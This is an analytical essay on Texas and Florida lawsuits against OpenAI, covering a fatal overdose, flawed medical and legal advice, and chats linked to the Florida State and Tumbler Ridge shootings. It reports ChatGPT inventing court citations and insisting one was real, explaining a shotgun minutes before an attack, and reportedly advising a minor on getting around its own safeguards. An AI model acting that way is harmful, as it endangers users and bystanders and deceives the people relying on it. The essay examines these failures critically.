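The toxicology report attributed Nelson's death to a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which probably depressed his nervous system until he could not breathe. He had been drinking, so he did not meet ChatGPT's condition about alcohol, and he may also have taken a stronger relative of kratom. Both points help OpenAI argue that its conduct did not cause his death. But a pharmacist would have asked whether he had been drinking, an obvious question for a user with Nelson's history. Smolin's main criticism is that AI does not ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires.

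OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. In CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, the company said that Nelson had used a version it no longer offers, that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care", and that OpenAI keeps improving its safeguards with clinicians. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that his parents allege ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. They also want the court to pause ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, until independent testers find it safe.

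### Two problems with using Nelson's case in Texas

The petition calls Nelson a Texas teenager, but he lived, studied and died in California. His only apparent link to Texas is that CBS News calls his parents "a Texas couple", and they may have moved there after he died. The sentence about the advice in Florida's complaint follows the CBS News article almost word for word, including its explanations of what kratom and Xanax are. Florida therefore probably got its "Texas teen" from CBS's "Texas couple", and Texas seems to have repeated the mistake. If the petition also cites Zane Shamblin, he is the better Texas example.

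The advertising also doesn't match Nelson's case well, because every OpenAI promotion that Florida dates came out after his death. His parents' complaint gives a different reason for his trust. When his mother questioned whether ChatGPT was always reliable, he told her that it "had to be right" because it had access to everything on the internet, according to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026). Earlier OpenAI advertising may have encouraged that idea, but he could have picked it up anywhere. Texas would have to find that advertising and show that he saw it, unless misleading advertising alone is enough for liability.

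Scott Winters, a former pastor who survived, makes a similar claim in his own lawsuit. He alleges that GPT-4o gave him inaccurate medical advice for months and steered him away from hospital while he developed blood clots in both lungs. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* announced the suit in July 2026. Nothing so far connects him to the Texas petition.

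### What happens when ordinary people ask for medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026), a randomised study in Nature Medicine, tested whether people judge medical problems better with a chatbot's help. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in Britain written descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten for which doctors had agreed on the right response. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

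The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

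People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question.

The models could usually recognise the illness, but in conversation, participants left out important symptoms and often failed to pick the right possibility when the models also offered wrong ones. If ChatGPT had no information about the alcohol, Nelson's last chat had the same weakness.

The models did worse at choosing what a person should do next than at diagnosis. Even when they were given a complete description directly, with no confused user in between, they chose wrongly more than four times in ten, so much of the error comes from the models themselves. This choice also matters more than the diagnosis, because someone who goes to hospital in time can leave the diagnosis to a doctor.

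The Florida Attorney General cites the study as evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous, and writes that people using AI "are misdiagnosed by the AI just as often" as if they had tried to diagnose themselves. This misstates the result, because the AI alone usually named a relevant condition and the control group could look things up. Even if Florida's description were right, "just as often" would mean that the chatbot did not make matters worse. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT failed to give ordinary people the expert help that OpenAI advertised, but it does little to show that people were safer without it.

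One example in the study gives Florida stronger support. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. A chatbot told one of them to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. One pair of chats cannot show how often this happens, but it illustrates unreliability well because neither user could tell from the reply whether the advice was right.

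### Lawyers and invented cases

The press release Klibanoff quotes does not identify the professionals who "have suffered public humiliation". Florida's main examples are cases in which judges fined lawyers for invented citations.

The best known is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case about a passenger's injury on a flight. A lawyer who thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine used it to find precedents, and it supplied several that did not exist. When he asked whether one was real, it answered that it was. The lawyer whom a California court fined in 2025 had instead written his own brief, asked ChatGPT to improve it, and filed the result without reading it through. The court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were invented.

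Legal citations are easy to fake convincingly because they follow a strict pattern of names, volume, page, court and year. A model can produce a correctly formatted citation for a case that never happened.

One Texas example is *Gauthier v. Goodyear*, an employment dispute. In November 2024, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Texas, which includes Collin County, fined a lawyer $2,000 and ordered him to take a course on generative AI because he had submitted a filing with two nonexistent cases and several invented quotations. The lawyer had used Claude, a chatbot made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, so the case would be weak evidence against OpenAI.

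Florida also quotes Mark Klingensmith, an appeals judge who says that filings with AI misuse have increased in his court. He refers to AI in general, so some of those filings may have involved products other than ChatGPT.

The chatbot was clearly wrong in these cases, and its errors cause real harm, since a client can lose an argument and the other side has to pay someone to search for cases that do not exist. But the lawyers are not very sympathetic victims, because checking a citation takes a few minutes and is part of their job. After the publicity around *Mata*, few can plausibly say they had no warning. People asking about their health or their taxes have a better excuse. Florida cites a test of tax questions in which ChatGPT told the user, "You do NOT need a CPA" (an accountant), and gave incorrect advice.

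### The 45% figure for news

Florida cites a study of news questions for a general error rate. It credits the BBC and the American broadcaster NPR, and writes that around 45% of inquiries about world events "produce errors and misrepresent news content". The European Broadcasting Union coordinated the study, published in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, and the BBC led it, with NPR among the participants.

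Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity news questions and graded about 3,000 answers. They checked whether each answer was accurate, cited its sources properly, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. Only 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. An entirely true answer could therefore count as faulty because it credited the wrong outlet. That matters more to broadcasters, who want credit for their work, than to someone who just wants to know what happened.

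The average also hides large differences between companies. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, Copilot in 37%, ChatGPT in 36% and Perplexity in 30%. The mean of the four is

(76 + 37 + 36 + 30) / 4 ≈ 45.

Without Gemini, the figure would be about 34 percent. Florida at least implied that the higher figure described ChatGPT, when Gemini, a Google product, had raised it. A fault in more than a third of answers is still a bad result for a product that OpenAI advertises as useful for research, and the correct number would have supported Florida's case almost as well.

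They also quote three conspiracy theories, one about the Holocaust, that ChatGPT endorsed somewhere in the 47,000 conversations The Washington Post reviewed. These quotations cannot show how often ChatGPT gives such answers.

### Newer models

Most of this evidence is about GPT-4o. Nelson and Winters used it, Bean and colleagues tested it, and it was ChatGPT's standard model when the broadcasters collected their answers in May and June 2025. Florida blames GPT-4o for many of the incidents in its complaint, according to Law360.

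OpenAI's own tests show large improvements since then. On HealthBench, which grades health answers against criteria written by doctors, GPT-4o scored 32% on realistic conversations and 0% on a set chosen for difficulty. Scores are the share of available points earned, after deductions for harmful content, so 0% does not mean every answer was wrong. By August 2025, a newer model had scored just under 70% on the realistic set. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that individual claims by GPT-5.4 were 33% less likely to be false than those by GPT-5.2, and that whole answers were 18% less likely to contain an error. The second improvement is smaller because a long answer contains many claims, and a single false one puts an error in the whole answer.

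These gains do not affect penalties for past conduct, and HealthBench may help Texas argue for those penalties. OpenAI published GPT-4o's 32% score on 12 May 2025, less than three weeks before Nelson died, so it already knew that the model did badly on health questions.

The parents' complaint also cites evidence about a newer product. In a test of ChatGPT Health, researchers used 60 cases written by clinicians and varied the details to get 960 answers. PPC Land reports that the system missed more than half of the high-risk emergencies, including cases of respiratory failure. Many of the cases were not emergencies, so this is not the error rate for all 960 answers. The cases also came with clear descriptions from professionals, and the experience of Bean's participants suggests that a frightened patient describing their own symptoms would get worse help.

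## Information given to people planning violence

Paxton's press release, which Klibanoff quotes, describes mass shooters "aided and abetted in deadly rampages". The petition seems more cautious. According to Bot Mutiny, it says that Phoenix Ikner asked ChatGPT questions leading up to the Florida State University shooting. Since the questions alone don't prove that ChatGPT helped him, Texas needs to show that the answers made the attack easier, or that OpenAI should have noticed that the questions pointed to violence. The evidence that OpenAI missed a warning is much stronger than the evidence that the answers made a difference.

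### Innocent questions that add up

Someone preparing an attack needs mostly ordinary facts. People ask when a building is busy to avoid a queue, and how a gun works because they have inherited one. A journalism student may ask why some school shootings get more coverage than others. Far more innocent people than dangerous ones ask each of these questions, and the danger shows only when one person asks all of them.

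An invented example shows how much it matters whether a safeguard reads the questions together. Suppose one user in a million is planning a shooting. Suppose also that planners are 20 times as likely as other users to ask when a particular building is busy, 20 times as likely to ask how to operate a gun, 50 times as likely to ask about coverage of school shootings, and 50 times as likely to ask what happens to the shooter afterwards. Even the most suspicious of these questions, taken alone, means only a 1 in 20,000 chance that the person is planning an attack. But if the questions are independent of each other, the odds for a person who asks all four are

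1/1,000,000 × 20 × 20 × 50 × 50 = 1,

which means the person is as likely as not to be a planner. Real questions aren't independent, because a crime novelist might well ask all four, so the true chance would be lower. It would probably still be far above 1 in 20,000.

Making a safeguard stricter won't fix this if it checks each message separately. If it blocked every question at the 1 in 20,000 level, it would turn away about 20,000 harmless users for each planner it stopped. It also has to check earlier messages, including those in other chats. The drawback is that OpenAI would be building risk profiles of many people who have done nothing wrong.

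Madison Askins, whom the Florida State gunman wounded, sued OpenAI and Altman in July 2026. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Askins, 2026) lists "cumulative risk detection across conversations" among the safety measures that she says were available. OpenAI seems not to have solved this problem by August 2025, four months after the shooting, when it wrote in a post about safeguards that it was still "researching ways to ensure robust behavior across multiple conversations". Its example was a user who mentions suicide in one chat and later starts another.

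### The Florida State University shooting

Shortly before noon on 17 April 2025, a gunman opened fire at the student union of Florida State University in Tallahassee. He killed Robert Morales, the campus dining director, and Tiru Chabba, a regional vice president at the catering company Aramark. Six other people had gunshot wounds, according to Police1's *Florida State University campus shooting records show police response*, although Chabba's widow says the number was five.

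Police shot and arrested Ikner, a 20-year-old student at the university. Prosecutors have charged him with murder and plan to seek the death penalty. His trial was due in October 2026, but WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim* reported that it could be delayed because the original judge had moved to an appeals court.

Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) draws on chat logs that Florida police obtained, and both Florida and Texas rely on the complaint. The State Attorney's Office had released thousands of records by April. News4JAX (2026) reports that these records show Ikner exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT over more than a year, or about 35 a day if the period was only slightly longer than a year.

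Ikner often used ChatGPT for ordinary things, such as help with homework and exercise routines, and advice on dating and how to style his hair. He told it that he was lonely, that women rejected him and that people had bullied him. It advised him to see a therapist about his depression. Joshi alleges that when Ikner asked about suicide, ChatGPT mostly answered with statistics and the effects on other people, and gave him a crisis hotline only twice.

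Other conversations were about Hitler, political violence and the Oklahoma City bombing. In the month before the attack, Ikner discussed several school shootings with ChatGPT, including one at Florida State in 2014. He also uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns. ChatGPT identified the guns and, at various times, explained how they worked.

WPTV describes records from the last few hours before the shooting that include questions about suicide and about when the student union was busiest. In a transcript quoted in WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026), Ikner asked what the point of life was "when everybody sees you as a bug", and ChatGPT tried to console him. He then asked how the country would react to a shooting at Florida State, and later what would happen to the shooter. ChatGPT answered both questions. Its last answer about firearms explained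 how to make a shotgun operable. WBBJ compared the logs with the police timeline and found that the first victim was shot less than three minutes after that answer.

OpenAI's failure is hard to excuse because the pattern was visible within a single day. A safeguard that looked back over that day, without reading all 13,000 messages, would have found discussion of suicide, crowds at a named building, a shooting at the same university and instructions for a gun.

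Joshi alleges either that ChatGPT "failed to connect the dots" or that OpenAI never properly designed it to recognise the threat. She also points out that, days before the shooting, ChatGPT recalled that Ikner had recently become a Christian. The memory feature was therefore working, but it may have kept only some of what Ikner had told ChatGPT.

Joshi goes further, claiming that the conversations would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was contemplating an imminent attack. Applied to most of the year's conversations, her claim is probably hindsight. Many lonely young men like shooting games and ask about Nazis, and almost none of them shoot anyone. None of the messages she quotes states an intention to kill. But I expect a careful person who read only the final day's messages would be alarmed, even without knowing how the day ended.

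### How the questions changed in the retelling

The lawsuits and press conferences tend to make Ikner's questions sound more incriminating than the quoted messages do. The Florida Attorney General's complaint says Ikner asked "how many people he'd need to kill to become notorious". Joshi does not quote the question but describes it as being about how many deaths a school shooting needs to make national news, and ChatGPT's reply discusses how the media usually behave. If Ikner wrote about people he himself would kill, he announced a plan, and even a safeguard that read only that message should have stopped him. But a journalism student could have written the same words if the question was about school shootings in general.

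Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, also told reporters that Ikner had asked what time to go to campus to encounter more people, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Joshi's complaint gives the question as "What time is busiest in the FSU student union?", without the purpose Uthmeier added. Florida's complaint quotes only the answer's remark about Friday evenings, although the attack took place on a Thursday. Joshi's complaint quotes the more relevant part, which gives weekday hours that include the time of the shooting.

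The most important discrepancy is over which gun ChatGPT explained just before the attack. Florida alleges that, minutes beforehand, ChatGPT explained how to operate the handgun that killed Morales and Chabba. Joshi and WBBJ both say the last-minute answer was about the shotgun. According to Joshi, the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner went back to his car for the handgun. If so, that answer probably contributed nothing to the deaths. Joshi also alleges that ChatGPT explained the handgun, but she does not say when.

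The Joshi and Askins complaints give different texts for what appears to be the same ChatGPT reply about a shooting at Florida State. The two versions start with the same sentence and then differ, so at least one was probably condensed despite being in quotation marks. Texas should quote the released logs rather than either complaint.

### What the answers added

Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is "not responsible" for the shooting. The company says ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage the crime. It also says it passed information to the police, which may have helped investigators but did not help the victims.

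The table compares ChatGPT's answers with what Ikner could have found through a search engine. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has tested it.

| Subject of the question | Who else might ask | Alleged answer | What it added to a web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the student union is busiest | A student avoiding a queue | The busiest hours | Almost nothing, since he studied there |
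| The guns in his photographs | Someone who has inherited a gun | What they were and how to operate them | Some speed, because he didn't need to know their names |
| How many deaths make a school shooting national news | A journalism student | A rough number, and circumstances that attract more attention | A ready-made summary of scattered facts |
| How the country would react to a shooting at Florida State | A worried student | A forecast of the news coverage, politics and mourning | A forecast written about his own university |
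| What happens to the shooter | A crime novelist | The legal process and likely punishment | Almost nothing |

Ikner had access to his stepmother's guns and knew the campus, and instructions for common firearms are easy to find. Askins's allegation that he "would have been unable to carry out" the attack without ChatGPT is therefore hard to believe.

The answer about news coverage is harder for OpenAI to defend. ChatGPT turned the history of school shootings into a rule of thumb connecting the number of deaths with fame, which goes beyond looking up a fact. Someone who wanted to be famous could treat that number as a target. Refusing would have done little harm to innocent users, since a journalism student could find research on the subject elsewhere. But nobody has shown that the answer changed what Ikner planned to do.

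ChatGPT also tends to offer more help than the user asked for. After explaining the shotgun, it offered to "tailor the answer" if he had a different model. In Askins's version, the reply about a shooting at Florida State ends by offering a breakdown of how students and faculty might feel. A search engine returns pages and leaves the user to interpret and apply them. ChatGPT does some of that work, so OpenAI's comparison with public sources is incomplete.

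OpenAI's denial that ChatGPT encouraged the crime is more convincing. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged" Ikner's delusions and helped convince him that change can require violence. The replies she quotes give information but don't praise violence, so she would need other quotations to support this stronger claim.

A refusal would probably have delayed Ikner only slightly, so a safeguard that alerted a person would have been more valuable. OpenAI said in its August 2025 post that it sends the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to human reviewers, who can ban accounts or contact the police. It is unclear whether this procedure already existed in April. Nobody could have done much in the last three minutes, but there was more time to respond after his earlier questions that day.

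### Florida's criminal investigation

Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI in early April 2026, after the release of Ikner's chat records, and said subpoenas would follow. On 21 April he announced a criminal investigation by Florida's Office of Statewide Prosecution. Fortune (2026) reports that the office's prosecutors had done an initial review of the logs to determine whether ChatGPT "aided or abetted" the crime.

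"If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", Uthmeier said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, published by the Florida Attorney General's Office. This is doubtful, because helping someone commit a crime generally makes a person guilty only if they meant to help with it. A librarian who answered the same questions without guessing their purpose would not be a murderer. Since ChatGPT isn't a person, prosecutors would have to look at what OpenAI and its employees knew and intended.

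Joshi and Askins both allege that ChatGPT never passed the conversations to a human reviewer. This allegation helps their civil claims because it suggests OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, but it makes a criminal case harder, since employees who never saw the messages could not have intended to help Ikner.

The criminal investigation was ongoing when Florida filed its civil suit on 1 June 2026, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. Texas doesn't need a criminal conviction to win under its consumer protection law, but it does need to connect the shooting to something OpenAI told consumers about safety. The people Ikner shot were not relying on OpenAI's advertising.

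### Other crimes in Florida's complaint

Florida's complaint also lists several violent crimes that Bot Mutiny does not mention in its account of the Texas petition.

Nahida Bristy and Zamil Limon, two University of South Florida graduate students, died in 2026. Florida alleges that Hisham Abugharbieh, the man accused of killing them, plotted the crime with ChatGPT, and that it advised him on disposing of bodies and altering a car's identification number. The complaint quotes none of ChatGPT's answers and cites no source for the allegation. Radio Royal reports that, according to prosecutors, Abugharbieh asked ChatGPT days before the students went missing about disposing of a human body.

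If the prosecutors are right, the case is quite different from Ikner's, because a question about disposing of a body is alarming by itself and a safeguard would not need to connect it with anything else. The question could still have an innocent explanation, such as a plot for a detective story. To judge whether ChatGPT helped, a court would need to see whether it refused, which would support OpenAI, or gave practical advice, which would support Florida.

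Matthew Livelsberger's case is closer to the pattern of separate, ordinary questions. Before he detonated a vehicle outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, he allegedly used ChatGPT for information about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The fireworks question is one a tourist might ask and a search engine could answer. Florida does not quote ChatGPT's replies, so there is little reason to think they gave him anything he couldn't have found elsewhere.

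The Las Vegas explosion may still matter because it happened on 1 January 2025, more than three months before the Florida State shooting. If OpenAI learned of Livelsberger's chats soon after the explosion, it had a concrete warning that a person could prepare an attack using answers that were each harmless on their own. That would support a claim that the company knew about the risk, even if ChatGPT made little difference to the explosion.

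Florida also cites Darron Lee, a former American football player suspected of stabbing his girlfriend to death. Lee allegedly asked whether a fall could explain puncture wounds. ChatGPT answered, then asked for details of the wounds and offered to help him "sanity-check" the explanation. The question is weak evidence that ChatGPT helps people plan violence, because it concerns an explanation for injuries and a worried relative might ask it too. But the offer is another example of ChatGPT volunteering to apply general information to a particular situation, which a search engine would not have done in the same way.

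The complaint also covers killings by Samuel Whittemore and Stein-Erik Soelberg, but mainly alleges that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions. These cases provide little evidence about whether ChatGPT gives useful information to people planning violence.

### A journalist's test

In May 2026, the magazine Mother Jones published a test in which its journalist Mark Follman posed as someone planning a mass shooting. According to the Florida Attorney General, ChatGPT responded to a question that referred to school shootings by recommending a rifle, which it wrote "could be a great choice for your needs". Florida says this advice was available with only a free account.

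This answer is worse than most of those Ikner allegedly received, because the question itself mentioned school shootings and gave a reason for caution without any context from an earlier chat. OpenAI also can't easily blame GPT-4o, which it had withdrawn from ChatGPT in February. If Follman ran the test shortly before publication, the answer came from a newer model.

But Florida quotes a single reply, and a journalist naturally reports the most shocking reply they get. It shows that the safeguard could fail in 2026, but not how often it did. The test also can't show whether the recommendation would have helped a real attacker, who could get opinions about rifles from a gun shop or an online forum.

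To measure how often ChatGPT helps people planning violence, researchers would need to test it in many conversations on the same subjects, some with signs of violent intent and some without. They would need to spread some of those signs over several chats, as Ikner did. They would also need to count how often ChatGPT refused harmless users, because a model that refused everyone who mentioned a gun would never help a school shooter choose one, but it would also refuse hunters.

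## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the failure to warn police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in northern British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier over violent content and decided not to tell the police.

The Texas petition's one sentence on the case, as Bot Mutiny reports it, mentions Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT but not the ban. This is odd, because OpenAI admits the ban, while the public knows little about the conversations. OpenAI's staff noticed a danger in her case and considered calling the police, whereas the dispute over Phoenix Ikner is about whether OpenAI should have noticed one.

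Texas's count of nine people killed is right only if it includes the shooter. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) lists eight victims: the shooter's mother and younger brother, killed at home, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Some early reports also counted a wounded victim who survived, so Texas may have copied an old figure. The mistake matters little to the legal claims, but like the description of Sam Nelson as a Texan, it suggests that nobody checked these passages closely.

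### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI's abuse detection flagged the account of Van Rootselaar, then 17, in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story after the shooting, reported that she had described scenarios of gun violence over several days.

About a dozen employees reviewed the account. Some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. These details come from Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which relies on the Journal. Edelson is not a neutral source, because it represents the Raine family against OpenAI, but OpenAI confirms that it considered a referral. It also seems unlikely that a dozen people would discuss a routine ban.

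British Columbia's lawsuit makes the stronger allegation that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and the leadership refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). If the team formally recommended it, OpenAI's leaders overruled the people whose job was to judge such cases, but if only some of the reviewers wanted to call, this was a disagreement about a hard case. OpenAI's internal records should show which happened.

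Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. It is unclear whether automatic detection ever flagged the second account. If she went on writing about violence there and nothing flagged it, OpenAI had a detection problem as well as a bad rule about when to call the police.

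An RCMP spokesman confirmed that OpenAI contacted police only after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

### How OpenAI decides whether to call the police

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company reviews accounts (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flags an account, and human reviewers then decide whether the user has broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. Breaking the rules is enough for a ban but not for a referral.

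In June 2025, OpenAI's threshold for alerting police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to the policy Edelson quotes. "Credible" excludes people who are writing fiction or joking, and "imminent" excludes anyone whose attack is still months away, as Van Rootselaar's was.

OpenAI may well have applied this rule correctly, because there may have been no plan to find at the time of the ban in June. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged James Cody Bryant, a man from Washington state, with conspiring with her. According to the criminal complaint, the two discussed the shooting in messages that began in November 2025, five months after the ban, and the target was apparently still changing in January.

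A rule that requires imminent danger excludes warnings that come months ahead, which are the most useful because they give police, doctors and relatives time to act. At Florida State University, by contrast, the last alarming answer came less than three minutes before the first victim was shot.

OpenAI has since loosened its rule for referring cases to police. O'Leary wrote that the company had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. She said a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will refer the case, and that under the new criteria it would report the account it banned in June 2025. This concession does not settle whether the old rule was negligent.

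O'Leary wrote that the work with experts began "several months" before her letter, so it probably started before the shooting. If the new criteria were also in force by then, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned for violence. That would have been a far smaller job than searching all its users' chats again, and it would have found Van Rootselaar's account. Nothing public shows that OpenAI did this.

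Canadian ministers were disappointed to hear of no substantial new safety measures at a meeting two days before the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary then promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on how sensitive the automated system is. The checks may matter most, since reviewers never see accounts the system fails to flag.

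In October OpenAI also announced changes to ChatGPT's answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT is supposed to be more careful with information a user could misuse when that user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. It is also supposed to give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and OpenAI plans to let it end chats in which a user fixates on violence. These measures could make ChatGPT less useful to an attacker, but they do not replace a referral, because the attacker could switch to another chatbot, where OpenAI would not see the chats.

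### Whether a call would have helped

British Columbia's lawyers wrote that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is fair, but it would be hard to prove that a call would have prevented the shooting, because the police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had come to her home several times over her mental health, most recently in spring 2025. Within the two years before the shooting, they had also seized guns there, which they later returned to their lawful owner.

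Police had once taken guns out of the shooter's house, and a relative told The Globe and Mail that they returned them about a month before the shooting. If so, a report from OpenAI in June would have been on file when police made that decision, and her violent fantasies would have been a strong reason not to return the guns. This gives the families a good answer if OpenAI argues that officers who had met her in person and removed the guns would have learned little from a chat log.

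Whether those guns played a part in the shooting is disputed. The RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main weapon used at the school, but a court filing from November alleges the police had returned a gun she later used. The answer will affect how much difference a call to police could have made.

OpenAI was not the only one that might have warned the police. Prosecutors allege that Bryant knew of the plan itself and told nobody. On the known facts, that would be much worse than what OpenAI's reviewers did, but it does not make the reviewers' information less useful.

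### The lawsuits and the sealed conversations

Victims' families sued OpenAI in California on 29 April 2026, and witnesses to the shooting filed 30 more suits in early September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September. The plaintiffs mainly claim that OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police.

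Altman had already apologised in an April letter to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). OpenAI responded more generally to the province's lawsuit, calling the shooting "an unspeakable tragedy" and saying it remained committed to working with governments and the police.

OpenAI has argued in its motions to dismiss that the cases belong in British Columbia, citing the local police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It could also blame these institutions at a trial. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, answered the motions by saying that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report.

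OpenAI has also tried to keep the chats secret. It refused to give them to British Columbia, and it is challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents related to the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In the California cases, it asked the court to seal the chats, citing provincial privacy law, the police investigation and a US law on stored communications.

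On 3 December, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected those arguments. She noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives.

The failure to warn is the better-supported complaint for now, but the logs could also show that ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar. Corley wrote that a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to a person "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, has reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made, suggested improvements to it, and advised her on getting around its own safeguards. If the logs confirm this, they will support the sentence in the Texas petition, and OpenAI will have to answer for ChatGPT's help as well as for its own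 failure to warn police.

For its deceptive practices claim, Texas could borrow from British Columbia's suit, which alleges that OpenAI "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe" while its protections were inadequate. Texas could argue that OpenAI kept making such assurances to Texans after June 2025, when a user had already alarmed its staff. That user was able to open another account, but OpenAI discovered this only in February 2026, so it knew less about the weakness of its protections before then.

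### Where to set the threshold

OpenAI's decision not to call the police is easier to fault after the shooting than it was in June 2025, when its reviewers were looking at one of many accounts containing violent material. Most of the people behind such accounts presumably never hurt anyone. If OpenAI lowered its threshold for contacting police, it would report more of the people who go on to hurt someone, but it would also hand over more private conversations from harmless people.

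An invented example shows how the balance changes. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers see 10,000 flagged accounts in three months, 20 of them belonging to people who will attempt serious violence.

| Rule for calling the police | Accounts referred | Dangerous people caught | Harmless people referred | Dangerous people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user states a target, means and time | 50 | 5 | 45 | 15 |
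| Signs of serious risk, without a full plan | 200 | 10 | 190 | 10 |
| Any lasting interest in violence | 5,000 | 18 | 4,982 | 2 |

Moving from the strictest rule to the middle one catches five more dangerous people and reports 145 more harmless people to police, or 29 for each dangerous person caught. Most people would probably accept 29 unnecessary police enquiries for a good chance of stopping a killing. Moving to the loosest rule reports about 600 harmless people for each extra dangerous person caught, and police with 5,000 reports might not take any of them seriously. OpenAI's change since June 2025 resembles the move to the middle rule, which is an improvement on numbers like these.

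The real numbers are mostly unknown. OpenAI reported making over 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026, slightly more than two a day. Even with the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had a year earlier, that is about one referral for every four million users, which is hardly mass reporting. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so some of the referrals may not concern planned violence.

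Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI also gave no baseline. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser criteria doubled the number of referrals or barely changed it. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. They will be far more useful if they include how often the police found a real threat, and how many violent offenders had accounts that OpenAI flagged but did not refer.

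OpenAI makes other kinds of reports far more often. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation between January and June 2026, about 700 a day. Those reports concern material that is often illegal in itself. Writing about a shooting is usually legal, so a reviewer has to predict what the writer will do, which is much harder. The same page lists only 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in those six months. Police can hardly ask about someone they have no reason to suspect, so OpenAI usually has to contact them first.

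A mistaken referral can send armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis. Users who know that their chats can reach the police may also stop confiding in ChatGPT, including suicidal people it might have persuaded to seek help. Milder steps, such as alerting a parent, would make some mistakes less harmful, but they would also be less effective against someone who already has access to guns.

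### Privacy claims in the same petition

Texas blames OpenAI for a shooting that closer attention to one user's chats might have prevented, but it also objects to the data OpenAI collects from minors and to the lack of tools for parents to limit how that data is shared. The Florida Attorney General goes further, alleging that OpenAI gathers private details about people's health, finances and relationships, often because ChatGPT prompts people to provide them.

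OpenAI found Van Rootselaar, then 17, by scanning her private messages. It also needs identifying data to recognise banned users who come back. When it refers a teenager to the police, it gives them the teenager's private conversations, possibly without the parents' knowledge.

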